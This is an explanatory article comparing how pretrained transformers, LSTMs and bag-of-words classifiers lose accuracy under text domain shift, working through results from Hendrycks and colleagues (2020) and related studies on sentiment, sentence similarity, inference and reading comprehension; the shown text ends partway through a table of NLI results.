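# Pretrained transformers, LSTMs and bag-of-words models under text domain shift

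## The models compared and the three explanations for the result

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Developers train it on labelled examples and usually test it on further examples from the same source. In use, it often receives text from other sources, and its accuracy then tends to fall. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups measured this fall for different kinds of model. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found across seven datasets that BERT and RoBERTa usually lost less accuracy than older designs. BERT is a neural network from Google, and RoBERTa is a retrained version of it from Facebook AI and the University of Washington. Both use the transformer architecture, had already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, and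 tended to score higher on familiar text. Any of these three properties could explain the smaller loss.

### Domain shift and the generalization gap

A domain shift is a change in the source of the text between training and testing. For example, a developer might train a classifier to label text as positive or negative on SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from short expert film reviews, and then run it on IMDb, a dataset of full-length reviews by ordinary visitors to a film website. The task is the same, but the IMDb texts are many times longer and looser in style, and a lay reviewer may spend paragraphs on the plot. SST-2, including its held-out test sentences, is the training domain (in-distribution, ID). IMDb, which is not used in task training, is the shifted domain (out-of-distribution, OOD).

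The labels also differ slightly because human annotators judged the sentiment of SST-2's sentences, while IMDb's labels are based on the reviewers' own ratings. According to *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022), IMDb reviews rated 4 or less out of 10 count as negative, those rated 7 or more count as positive, and the dataset has no neutral reviews.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines domain shifts as changes in the distribution of inputs, P₀(X) ≠ P̃(X). It divides naturally occurring shifts into changes of genre, such as from expert to lay film reviews, and changes of sub-population, such as from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Chinese restaurants on the same website.

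The generalization gap is the score on the training domain minus the score on the shifted domain. A classifier with 90% accuracy on SST-2 and 82% on IMDb has a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap is negative if the shifted test set is easier. The gap means little without the two scores, because a classifier that guesses at random scores about 50% on both datasets and has almost no gap.

### From a sentence to a prediction

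Unlike an LSTM, a bag-of-words model ignores word order. It counts how often each word in its vocabulary appears in a text, multiplies each count by a weight learned from the labelled reviews, and uses the sum to decide the label. "Good, not dull" and "dull, not good" contain the same words, so the model gives them the same label and gets one of them wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues still had a reason to test such a model under domain shift. It has high bias and low variance, meaning that it is too rigid to fit many quirks of its training data, so its performance might stay stable in other domains.

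A bag-of-words model also treats every word in isolation. If "tedious" never occurs in the training reviews, the model has no useful weight for it. Static word embeddings soften this problem by giving each word one fixed vector, learned from unlabelled text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so what a classifier learns about "dull" can carry over to "tedious". The word2vec method learns vectors by prediction: one variant predicts the surrounding words from a given word, and another predicts the word from its surroundings. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started instead from a table of counts Xᵢⱼ, the number of times word j occurs near word i, and fitted the vectors so that

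wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the vector of word i, w̃ⱼ is a second vector used for word j when it appears as a neighbour, and the b terms are numbers that account for how frequent each word is. The fit gives rare pairs less weight because their counts are noisy. The method is based on the idea that ratios of these frequencies carry meaning. In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "water", which is related to both, the ratio was only 1.36.

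The simplest classifier built on such vectors averages them over the whole text and passes the average to a small neural network. Averaging discards word order, so the two verdicts are still indistinguishable.

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network: it reads the vectors one token at a time and carries a memory state from each step to the next. Gates control that memory. Mueller (2026), in *Neural Sequence Modeling*, defines a gate as a learned mechanism for filtering or transmitting information. At step t the network updates its memory c by

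cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

where gₜ is new content computed from the current token and the previous output, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. An output gate then selects what to pass on. Since "not" changes the memory before "dull" arrives, order can affect the result. A final layer turns a summary of the text, often the output after the last token, into a label.

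A convolutional network (ConvNet) slides learned filters along the text. Each filter covers a few neighbouring words and responds strongly to some pattern, such as "not dull". A typical text ConvNet keeps the strongest response of each filter and uses those to classify the text. It detects short phrases well, but a single layer of filters misses connections between distant words.

A transformer processes all tokens in parallel through self-attention. It computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of dimensions in a key. BERT Base, the smaller version of BERT, has 12 such layers, each of which computes 12 sets of attention weights in parallel. *Masked Language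 Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) contrasts the resulting vectors, which differ for the same word in different contexts, with those of word2vec and GloVe. For example, BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence of "flat", while GloVe uses the same one for a rented flat and flat acting. For classification, BERT places a special marker in front of the text and predicts the label from the marker's final vector.

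### Pretraining, fine-tuning and RoBERTa

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, needs no labels. The network learns to predict a randomly selected 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. If "hairy" is selected in "my dog is hairy", it is replaced with a mask symbol 80% of the time, replaced with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and left unchanged the remaining 10%. This mixture compensates for the absence of the mask symbol from the later task data. Training minimises the average of −log P(correct word) over the selected tokens. The network also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text or came from elsewhere. The pretraining text consisted of 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and training made about 40 passes over it.

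Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. Classification adds only an output layer with one weight vector per label. To separate positive from negative reviews, BERT Base needs 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights in addition to its roughly 110 million pretrained parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts both the new and the pretrained weights. In an LSTM that takes GloVe vectors as input, only the word vectors are pretrained. The network that combines them into a judgement starts from random values.

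Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and masked-word objective in *RoBERTa* but changed the training. They increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes by adding news, web pages and stories. They trained for longer, used batches of about 8,000 sequences instead of BERT's 256, and drew a new random mask each time a sequence came up. They also dropped the next-sentence prediction task and enlarged the vocabulary from 30,000 to 50,000 word pieces.

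Most of the improvement on familiar data came from the new training recipe rather than from more text. On MNLI, a benchmark for the inference task described below, BERT Large (the 340-million-parameter version) scored 86.6%. The new recipe reached 89.0% on roughly the original text, 89.3% on the tenfold corpus, and 90.2% after five times as many training steps. Even the run on the original text processed about three times as many sequences as BERT. RoBERTa and BERT therefore differ in the amount of training as well as in the data, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the effect of the corpus's size from that of its diversity.

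### Tasks and scores

Most of the studies use one or more of three tasks. In sentiment analysis, a model classifies the opinion in a text, such as a film review. In natural language inference (NLI), it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "The critic walked out after twenty minutes", the sentence "The critic left early" follows, "The critic stayed to the end" is a contradiction, and "The critic hated the lead actor" is neither. For both tasks, studies usually measure accuracy, the share of correct labels. The NLI dataset MNLI contains sentence pairs from ten genres, so researchers can train a model on telephone conversations and test it on letters.

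In extractive reading comprehension, a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a passage. SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task, has about 100,000 questions on passages from Wikipedia. BERT learns two extra vectors for the task, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The score of a span from token i to token j is S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, where Tᵢ is the final vector of token i, and BERT returns the span with the highest score.

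Exact match is the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word. F1, which gives partial credit, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that are in the prediction). If the reference is "Walden Pond" and the model returns "near Walden Pond", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while exact match is 0.

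### What changes between a GloVe LSTM and BERT

A benchmark that compares an LSTM using GloVe vectors with BERT tests differences in architecture and pretraining together. The GloVe figures in the table are for the largest of the original releases, which the Stanford NLP Group distributes.

| Factor | LSTM with GloVe vectors | BERT Base |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Recurrent, one token at a time | 12 layers of self-attention over all tokens |
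| Size | About 659 million numbers in the word table, plus the LSTM | About 110 million parameters |
| What is pretrained | Word vectors only | Whole network except the task's output layer |
| Pretraining objective | Fit co-occurrence counts | Predict masked words; recognise the next passage |
| Pretraining text | 840 billion tokens of web text | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
| Tokenization | Whole words, vocabulary of 2.2 million | Word pieces, vocabulary of 30,000 |

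GloVe was trained on far more text than BERT. Its word table also holds about six times as many numbers as BERT Base has parameters, based on the table size given in Wolfram's *GloVe 300-Dimensional Word Vectors Trained on Common Crawl 840B*, although a single review uses only the rows for its own words. It is harder to establish what GloVe's training text contained because the 2014 release did not carefully document its data versions and preprocessing, as Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) point out in *A New Pair of GloVes*.

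Tokenization could matter under domain shift too. Wolfram's version of the GloVe table gives every word outside its vocabulary the same vector of zeros, while BERT can break an unfamiliar word into pieces that it has vectors for. On sentence pairs, BERT also processes both sentences as one sequence, so attention can link a word in one to a word in the other. The LSTMs of Hendrycks and colleagues encode each sentence separately, so only the finished vectors can be compared.

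### The three explanations

According to the pretraining explanation, BERT generalizes better because of what it learned before it received any labelled reviews. A network that already has usable representations of many kinds of prose may depend less on patterns peculiar to SST-2. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the text, its quantity, and self-supervised training, in which the correct answers come from the text itself, may have helped. They add that quantity alone cannot explain the result, because GloVe was also trained on a large corpus.

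According to the architecture explanation, the advantage comes from self-attention, which connects any two words directly. An LSTM has to carry information in its memory through all the words between them. This difference may matter more when reviews grow from one sentence to several paragraphs. Architecture and pretraining can vary independently. ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, consists of LSTMs pretrained on unlabelled text, and a developer can train a transformer from random weights on the task alone.

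The accuracy explanation is that BERT's score on the shifted domain may simply follow from its higher score on the training domain. A smaller generalization gap does not rule this out, because a more accurate model can have a smaller gap even when the same formula gives every model's shifted-domain score. For example, if that score is always 1.5 times the training-domain score minus 55, a model with 80% on the training domain gets 65% on the shifted one, a gap of 15 points, while a model with 90% gets 80%, a gap of 10. Some later studies therefore measure effective robustness, which is how far a model's shifted-domain score lies above the score that such a line predicts.

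Comparing models with equal training-domain accuracy would test the explanations more strictly. A researcher could fine-tune BERT on fewer labelled reviews so that it scores 87% on SST-2, the same as an LSTM, and then run both on IMDb. If accuracy explains the result, the two should score the same there. The pretraining and architecture explanations both predict a higher score for BERT, so separating them requires other comparisons, also at equal accuracy. For a transformer and an LSTM that both lack pretraining, the architecture explanation predicts that the transformer will do better on IMDb, and the pretraining explanation predicts a tie. For a pretrained and an unpretrained LSTM, the pretraining explanation predicts that the pretrained one will do better, and the architecture explanation predicts a tie.

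More than one explanation may be true. Pretraining might raise accuracy on the training domain, and that gain might carry over to the shifted domain. Comparing models with equal training-domain accuracy would then show no difference on the shifted domain, even though pretraining had caused the improvement.

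## The seven-dataset comparison of 2020

In July 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues published a comparison of thirteen models on seven datasets. An LSTM and BERT Base scored almost the same on IMDb, so comparing them comes close to the equal-accuracy test described above. BERT Base then did much better than the LSTM on SST-2. The transformers' performance dropped far less than the older models' on sentence similarity, but no less than that of the better older models on restaurant reviews. The published results include no older models for two of the datasets.

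### Datasets, models and tuning

Hendrycks and colleagues created domain shifts in two ways. They split some datasets by metadata, such as the type of restaurant under review, and they paired SST-2 with IMDb because both consist of film reviews. They trained each model on one domain, then tested it on held-out text from that domain and on text from the others. Unlike in domain adaptation, a separate line of research, the model could not learn from the new domain before the test.

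| Data | Task and score | Domains | Older models with published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Positive or negative; accuracy | Short expert reviews, long lay reviews | 7 |
| Yelp | Positive or negative; accuracy | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | 7 |
| Amazon | One to five stars; accuracy | Five kinds of clothing, music, films | 0 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences; correlation | Two sources of captions, two of news | 7 |
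| ReCoRD | Reading comprehension; exact match | CNN, Daily Mail | 1 |
| MNLI | Natural language inference; accuracy | Telephone calls, face-to-face talk, letters | 0 |

The seven older models are a bag-of-words model and six models built on static word embeddings, each pairing word2vec or GloVe vectors with a plain average, an LSTM or a convolutional network. For reading comprehension, the group used DocQA, an earlier question-answering model, with GloVe vectors. The main transformers are BERT Base, BERT Large and the large version of RoBERTa. The study also includes DistilBERT, a small network trained to imitate BERT, and ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses weights across layers, mainly to examine compression and size.

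For the older models, the group chose the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) that gave the best validation score on the training domain. It fine-tuned the transformers using BERT's standard procedure with light tuning. This suggests that if the tuning effort was unequal, the older models received more. Choosing settings by their score on the training domain kept the shifted domains out of model selection, but it could also favour settings that suit only the training domain.

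### Film reviews

Hendrycks and colleagues trained each model once on SST-2 and once on IMDb, and tested each trained version on both datasets. They calculated the gaps before rounding, so some differ by 0.1 from the difference between the printed scores.

| Model | Trained on SST-2: SST-2 | IMDb | Gap | Trained on IMDb: IMDb | SST-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 6.8 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.6 |
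| word2vec average | 81.4 | 76.4 | 5.0 | 84.8 | 68.5 | 16.3 |
| word2vec LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 | 9.5 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 26.3 |
| word2vec ConvNet | 85.3 | 81.0 | 4.4 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 8.0 |
| GloVe average | 80.3 | 74.5 | 5.8 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 6.1 |
| GloVe LSTM | 87.4 | 82.1 | 5.3 | 91.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
| GloVe ConvNet | 84.8 | 81.0 | 3.8 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
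| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 2.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.4 |

The direction of the shift makes a large difference for the seven older models. On average, they lose 5.8 points after training on SST-2 and 12.4 after training on IMDb, while the three transformers lose 4.2 and 4.0. A possible reason is that a model can do well on long reviews by adding up many weak clues to the writer's opinion, but a single sentence offers only a few.

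The bag-of-words model was as stable as Hendrycks and colleagues had thought it might be. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, it lost 7.6 points, less than either LSTM. It scored 78.3% on SST-2, well above the word2vec LSTM's 63.7% but more than nine points below BERT Base.

Among the models trained on IMDb, the GloVe LSTM and BERT Base have nearly the same IMDb accuracy, at 91.3% and 91.8%. On SST-2 they score 79.9% and 87.6%, so BERT Base's lead grows from 0.5 to 7.7 points. The two ConvNets both score 91.0% on IMDb but only 83.0% and 80.0% on SST-2. If a model's SST-2 score depended only on its IMDb score, and each extra point on IMDb added as much as 1.5 points on SST-2, BERT Base would lead the LSTM by less than one point on SST-2. Training-domain accuracy alone therefore does not explain the result, and pretraining and architecture both remain possible causes.

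In the opposite direction, however, the GloVe ConvNet trained on SST-2 loses 3.8 points on IMDb, while BERT Base loses 4.4 and BERT Large 5.3. The ConvNet is the most robust of the three by the generalization gap, but it also has the lowest IMDb score, at 81.0% against 87.5% for BERT Base.

No older model trained on SST-2 comes near BERT's accuracy there, so no pair can be matched on accuracy in this direction. A least-squares line through the seven older models predicts IMDb scores of 85.2% for BERT Base, 86.7% for BERT Large and 88.5% for RoBERTa. Their actual scores are 2.3, 1.6 and 4.3 points higher, and these gaps are their effective robustness relative to the seven older models. However, the older models themselves lie up to 3.3 points from the line, and the predictions extrapolate beyond the scores used to fit it. BERT's results in this direction are therefore compatible with the accuracy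 explanation, and RoBERTa's advantage is only slightly clearer.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether the SST-2 classifiers gave low confidence to text that was not a film review. They measured confidence as the probability of the predicted label and flagged every text below a threshold. The texts that were not film reviews came from five datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions, and the threshold was set to catch 95% of them. The false alarm rate was the share of genuine SST-2 sentences flagged by mistake, which would be 95% with random guessing. The mean rate was 92.2% for the word2vec LSTM, 88.4% for the bag-of-words model, 63.1% for the GloVe ConvNet and 30.5% for BERT Large. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on both sets of film reviews but had a rate of 43.0%, so models that generalized better were not always better at detecting other kinds of text.

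### Sentence similarity

The largest differences come from STS-B, a dataset of sentence pairs that human annotators rated for similarity from 0 to 5. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017), which introduced the benchmark, gives examples that were hard for the best systems of the time. One is the pair "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe", which annotators rated 1.8 on average. Four of the five leading systems scored it above 4.5, presumably because the sentences share nearly all their words.

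The score on STS-B is Pearson's correlation between the model's ratings x and the human ratings y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

It equals 1 when the two sets of ratings lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Studies usually multiply it by 100. Hendrycks and colleagues used two sources of captions, Images and MSRvid (video descriptions), and two sources of news, Headlines and MSRpar. Each cell below gives the score on the training source, then the score on the other source of the same genre.

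| Training source → shifted source | word2vec LSTM | word2vec ConvNet | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images → MSRvid | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| MSRvid → Images | 85.9 → 45.6 | 85.0 → 54.3 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 93.9 → 86.8 | 94.9 → 90.4 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
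| MSRpar → Headlines | 46.7 → 10.3 | 49.8 → 23.7 | 78.8 → 73.0 | 81.6 → 71.7 | 86.8 → 83.9 |

The study's headline result, that an LSTM declined by "over 35%" while RoBERTa improved slightly, comes from the first row. The LSTM fell by 37.4 points on the correlation scale, about half of its original score. RoBERTa's rise of 0.1 points amounts to no change.

The transformers are not always this stable. From Headlines to MSRpar, RoBERTa loses 15.8 points and BERT Large loses 24.7. The bag-of-words model loses fewer points than BERT Large, 16.7, but its score falls from 26.8 to 10.1, while BERT Large still scores 63.6 on MSRpar.

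The main contrast is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs. The standard STS-B test split has 250 pairs from each of these sources, which gives approximate 95% confidence intervals of 27 to 48 for the LSTM's score of 38.3 and 93 to 96 for RoBERTa's 94.3.

The models also differ in how they process sentence pairs, and this difference is harder to dismiss. BERT reads the two sentences together, while the older models encode each one separately and score the pair by the cosine similarity of the two vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) isolates part of this difference by using the same pretrained network both ways on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When training and test pairs covered the same topics, reading the arguments together gave a rank correlation of 74.8 and encoding them separately gave 74.1. When the test topic was absent from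 training, the scores were 57.2 and 50.7. Separate encoding thus lowered the correlation by less than one point on familiar topics and by 6.6 on an unfamiliar one. A similar reduction on STS-B would explain part of the LSTM's decline, though far less than 37 points.

The older models also had little training data. In the standard split, three of the four sources have 1,000 training pairs each, and the fourth, Headlines, has 1,999. An LSTM must learn to combine word vectors from those pairs alone, while BERT starts with a pretrained network.

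This training may even have damaged the word vectors for use on other sources. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, averages of word2vec vectors with no training on similarity score 56.5 on the whole STS-B test set. The word2vec averages of Hendrycks and colleagues score 61.4 on Images after training on Images, but only 23.7 after training on MSRvid. The comparison is rough because the whole test set mixes several sources. Still, the averages might have scored higher on the shifted domain without any similarity training.

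An LSTM that encodes sentences separately can score higher than 38 on STS-B. *Sentence-BERT* reports a rank correlation of 68.0 on the whole test set for InferSent, a bidirectional LSTM on GloVe vectors that was trained on inference data but not on STS-B. The STS-B results are therefore strong evidence about the particular systems compared, but weaker evidence about LSTMs in general.

### Restaurant reviews, inference and product reviews

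On Yelp, Hendrycks and colleagues trained on reviews of one type of restaurant and tested on the other three, which gives twelve shifts. They describe pretrained transformers as typically the most robust models on this dataset, but averaged over the twelve shifts, the main transformers have little advantage over LSTMs and ConvNets. BERT Base loses 0.8 points and RoBERTa 0.9, while the word2vec LSTM loses 0.8 and the GloVe ConvNet 0.7. Only the models that ignore word order lose clearly more, between 2.4 and 3.9 points. BERT Base is more accurate than the word2vec LSTM by the same average margin, 2.7 points, on both familiar and unfamiliar cuisines.

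Most of the individual Yelp gaps are too small to interpret. Of the 176 accuracies in the Yelp table, 175 are multiples of 0.2, which is what a test set of 500 reviews would produce, since each review would then count for 0.2 points. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 90% accuracy on 500 reviews, the standard error is 1.3 points. A gap compares two separate test sets, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 1.9 points, and chance alone could produce gaps of up to about 3.7 points in either direction. BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa have no Yelp gaps that large. The LSTMs and ConvNets have larger gaps only in the shift from Italian to Chinese restaurants, where the two LSTMs lose 5.8 and 6.4 points and the GloVe ConvNet loses 5.0, while BERT Base loses 2.0. The averages over twelve shifts are more reliable than single gaps, because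 each test set counts equally as familiar and unfamiliar text, so the effect of an easy sample largely cancels out.

The same formula supports the matched pair from IMDb. BERT Base leads the GloVe LSTM by 7.7 points, and the standard error of that lead would be about 2.3 points even if the SST-2 test had contained only 500 sentences.

This calculation covers only the choice of test examples. Two training runs of the same model can also differ, because the order of the training examples and the starting values of new weights are random. Hendrycks and colleagues give one score per model and no spread over runs. In *Sentence-BERT*, ten fine-tuning runs of BERT Base on STS-B had a spread of 0.76 points on familiar data. Variation on a shifted domain could be larger. The two LSTMs trained on IMDb differ only in their word vectors, but their scores are 1.4 points apart on IMDb and 16.2 apart on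 SST-2. Repeated runs would show whether the word vectors or chance variation in training caused the larger gap.

The published table contains only pretrained transformers for MNLI. BERT Base, trained on telephone conversations, scores 81.4% on them, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa scores between 89.4% and 90.0% on all three. The standard MNLI test has 2,000 sentence pairs per genre, so the standard error of a difference between two genres is about 1.2 points for BERT Base, and both models' changes from their telephone scores are smaller than that.

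Older models barely lose accuracy on MNLI either. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced the dataset, includes a model that represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors. After training on telephone conversations, it scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a point more than on telephone conversations. The paper also gives results for models trained on five genres together and tested on those five and on five others. The sum of word vectors scored 64.8% on the familiar genres and 64.5% on the new ones. A bidirectional LSTM scored 66.9% on both, and ESIM, a stronger LSTM-based model, scored 72.3% and 72.1%.

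MNLI's creators expected the differences between genres to become clearer once models could fit the training genres better. BERT and RoBERTa did fit them much better, but the gap between genres stayed near zero. Transformers are therefore stable across genres on MNLI, but no more so than the models they replaced.

The published Amazon results also include no older model, so they don't show whether an LSTM would have done worse than BERT Base. Hendrycks and colleagues sampled 50,000 reviews from each of seven product categories and charted BERT Base's accuracy for every combination of training and test category. BERT Base carries over well between closely related categories, such as men's and women's clothing, and poorly from baby clothing to music.

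### Reading comprehension and the difficulty of the test

ReCoRD contains questions about news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. When trained on CNN, DocQA, the only older model tested on ReCoRD, gets 39.0% of answers exactly right on CNN and 29.7% on the Daily Mail, a loss of 9.3 points. When trained on the Daily Mail, it scores 30.8% there and 36.9% on CNN, a gain of 6.2 points. BERT Base loses 6.6 points going from CNN to the Daily Mail and gains 3.6 going the other way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the two test sets differ in difficulty. However, their main-text chart for ReCoRD shows only models trained on CNN, which makes the difference in difficulty look like a failure to generalize.

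Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, propose a second reference point. They compare the model with a copy trained on the domain of the test. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, ST its score on the target domain, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain. They define

source drop = SS − ST

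target drop = TT − ST

The source drop is the generalization gap under another name. Subtracting one definition from the other gives

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The last term, the in-domain difference, involves no change of domain between training and testing. It is positive when the target domain is harder even for a model trained on it. For DocQA trained on CNN, the source drop of 9.3 points is the sum of an in-domain difference of 8.2 (39.0 minus 30.8) and a target drop of 1.1 (30.8 minus 29.7). In the other direction, there is a target drop of 2.1 points despite the apparent gain, because DocQA trained on the Daily Mail does worse on CNN than DocQA trained on CNN.

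Calderon and colleagues call a shift "classic" when the source drop and the target drop are both positive, "observed" when only the source drop is positive, and "unobserved" when only the target drop is. If both are negative, the shift poses no challenge. For DocQA, the shift from CNN to the Daily Mail is classic, and the reverse shift is unobserved.

They measured both drops across more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models, using domains with equal amounts of labelled data within each task. For fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference accounted for an average of 75% of the variance in source drops on question answering and 83% on natural language inference. On sentiment analysis it accounted for 34%, so a large source drop there is less likely to reflect only a difference in difficulty. All the models were pretrained transformers, so the results do not show how older designs compare.

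Hendrycks and colleagues trained on both members of each pair, so their tables allow the same calculation. This calculation reverses the contrary case from the film reviews. The GloVe ConvNet trained on SST-2 scores 81.0% on IMDb, ten points less than the same design trained on IMDb, while BERT Base has a target drop of 4.3 points. IMDb was easier than SST-2 for the ConvNet, which hid most of its loss, but the two were equally hard for BERT Base. From IMDb to SST-2, however, the word2vec ConvNet has a target drop of only 2.3 points, while BERT Base's is again 4.3. The GloVe LSTM in the matched pair has a target drop of 7.5 points.

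Neither measure is neutral for a single shift, but their averages agree when every domain is the source as often as it is the target, because the in-domain differences then cancel out. The table below gives the average loss in points for each group of domains in the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, taken over all directions, with STS-B rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | SST-2 and IMDb | STS-B | Yelp | ReCoRD |
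|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 7.2 | 38 | 2.5 | – |
| word2vec average | 10.7 | 37 | 2.4 | – |
| word2vec LSTM | 17.9 | 46 | 0.8 | – |
| word2vec ConvNet | 6.2 | 34 | 0.9 | – |
| GloVe average | 5.9 | 46 | 3.9 | – |
| GloVe LSTM | 8.4 | 37 | 1.3 | – |
| GloVe ConvNet | 7.4 | 33 | 0.7 | – |
| DocQA | – | – | – | 1.6 |
| BERT Base | 4.3 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| BERT Large | 4.8 | 11 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
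| RoBERTa | 3.1 | 6 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

With difficulty balanced in this way, the transformers keep their advantage on film reviews and sentence similarity. On ReCoRD, BERT does not have this advantage over DocQA, even though BERT Large answers about twice as many questions correctly.

The remedy requires labelled training data from the target domain, which a developer facing a new domain often lacks. The target drop also depends on how much of that data there is. A model trained on a small target dataset gives a low TT, which makes the transferred model look better than it is.

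### The objection that the domains are too similar

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that studies of this kind underestimate the problem because their domains are too similar. They measured similarity with SimCSE, which turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. They averaged the vectors in each dataset and took the cosine similarity between each pair of averages. On a scale where 100 means identical, SST and IMDb score 84.6, the third-highest of the 21 pairs among seven sentiment datasets.

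They also fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained transformer from Google, to classify Amazon product reviews as positive, neutral or negative. It scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb, but only 47.4% on DynaSent, a collection of short texts that includes sentences written to mislead sentiment classifiers. These results suggest that testing only on film and product reviews could make a model look robust when it would fail elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called BOSS from harder combinations of datasets, and the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists it among the main tests of this kind.

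Their own figures show that similarity does not determine difficulty. By their measure, Amazon is less similar to IMDb (36.7) than to DynaSent (57.3), yet the model did far better on IMDb. Yelp and DynaSent are the most similar pair, at 89.0, yet the same model scored 89.3% on Yelp. The low score on DynaSent is more likely due to how its creators chose and wrote its sentences than to an unfamiliar subject. IMDb is also easier in this experiment because it has no neutral reviews, but that cannot explain the high score on Yelp, which has them.

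Yuan and colleagues favored test sets on which the T5 model's score fell most. Calderon and colleagues class Yuan et al.'s benchmark as a challenge set, meaning one that selects especially hard examples, and warn that a large source drop on such data may reflect difficulty rather than poor transfer. Testing a T5-large trained on DynaSent itself would help distinguish the two. If that model also scored poorly on DynaSent, the fall from 90.9% to 47.4% would be weak evidence about the effect of domain shift.

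The objection is stronger against the claim that pretrained transformers are robust in general than against the claim that they are more robust than older models. Despite the high SimCSE similarity between IMDb and SST-2, the word2vec LSTM lost 26.3 points in the move from IMDb to SST-2, and the GloVe LSTM lost 11.4. The average vectors may capture the datasets' shared subject but miss other differences, such as length. In the versions that Yuan and colleagues used, IMDb test reviews average 229 words and SST test sentences average 19.

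Yuan and colleagues tested no LSTMs or bag-of-words models, so their results do not show whether the transformers' advantage would persist on harder shifts. The closest evidence in the 2020 study is the shift from Headlines to MSRpar, where even RoBERTa's score fell by 15.8 points. After that shift, the three transformers score between 63.6 and 75.5, while no older model exceeds 25.9. This advantage is large, but the older models again had to encode the two sentences separately.

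## Other direct comparisons between 2019 and 2021

Several other studies tested BERT and older models on the same shifts in natural language inference and reading comprehension, tasks for which the 2020 benchmark has few or no older models. The inference studies also help with the problem of separate encoding, because some LSTM-based inference models compare the two sentences word by word.

### Inference across datasets

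*Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) trained six models on one natural language inference dataset and tested them on others. BiLSTM-max reads each sentence separately with a bidirectional LSTM, and HBMP is a more elaborate model of the same type. ESIM adds attention between the words of the two sentences. KIM also has this attention and uses WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. ESIM + ELMo is ESIM with vectors from ELMo, the pretrained LSTM. The sixth model is BERT Base.

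Two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, differ in their source text. The first sentence of every SNLI pair is a photo caption, while MNLI draws on ten genres of speech and writing. Both datasets were collected with the same crowdsourcing method and nearly the same instructions, so moving from one to the other changes the text much more than the meaning of the labels. The table gives accuracy on the training domain, accuracy on the shifted domain, and the loss in points, with the loss as a share of the training-domain score in brackets.

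| Model | SNLI → MNLI | Loss | MNLI → SNLI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 → 55.7 | 30.4 (35%) | 73.1 → 63.8 | 9.3 (13%) |
| HBMP | 86.6 → 56.3 | 30.3 (35%) | 73.2 → 65.3 | 7.9 (11%) |
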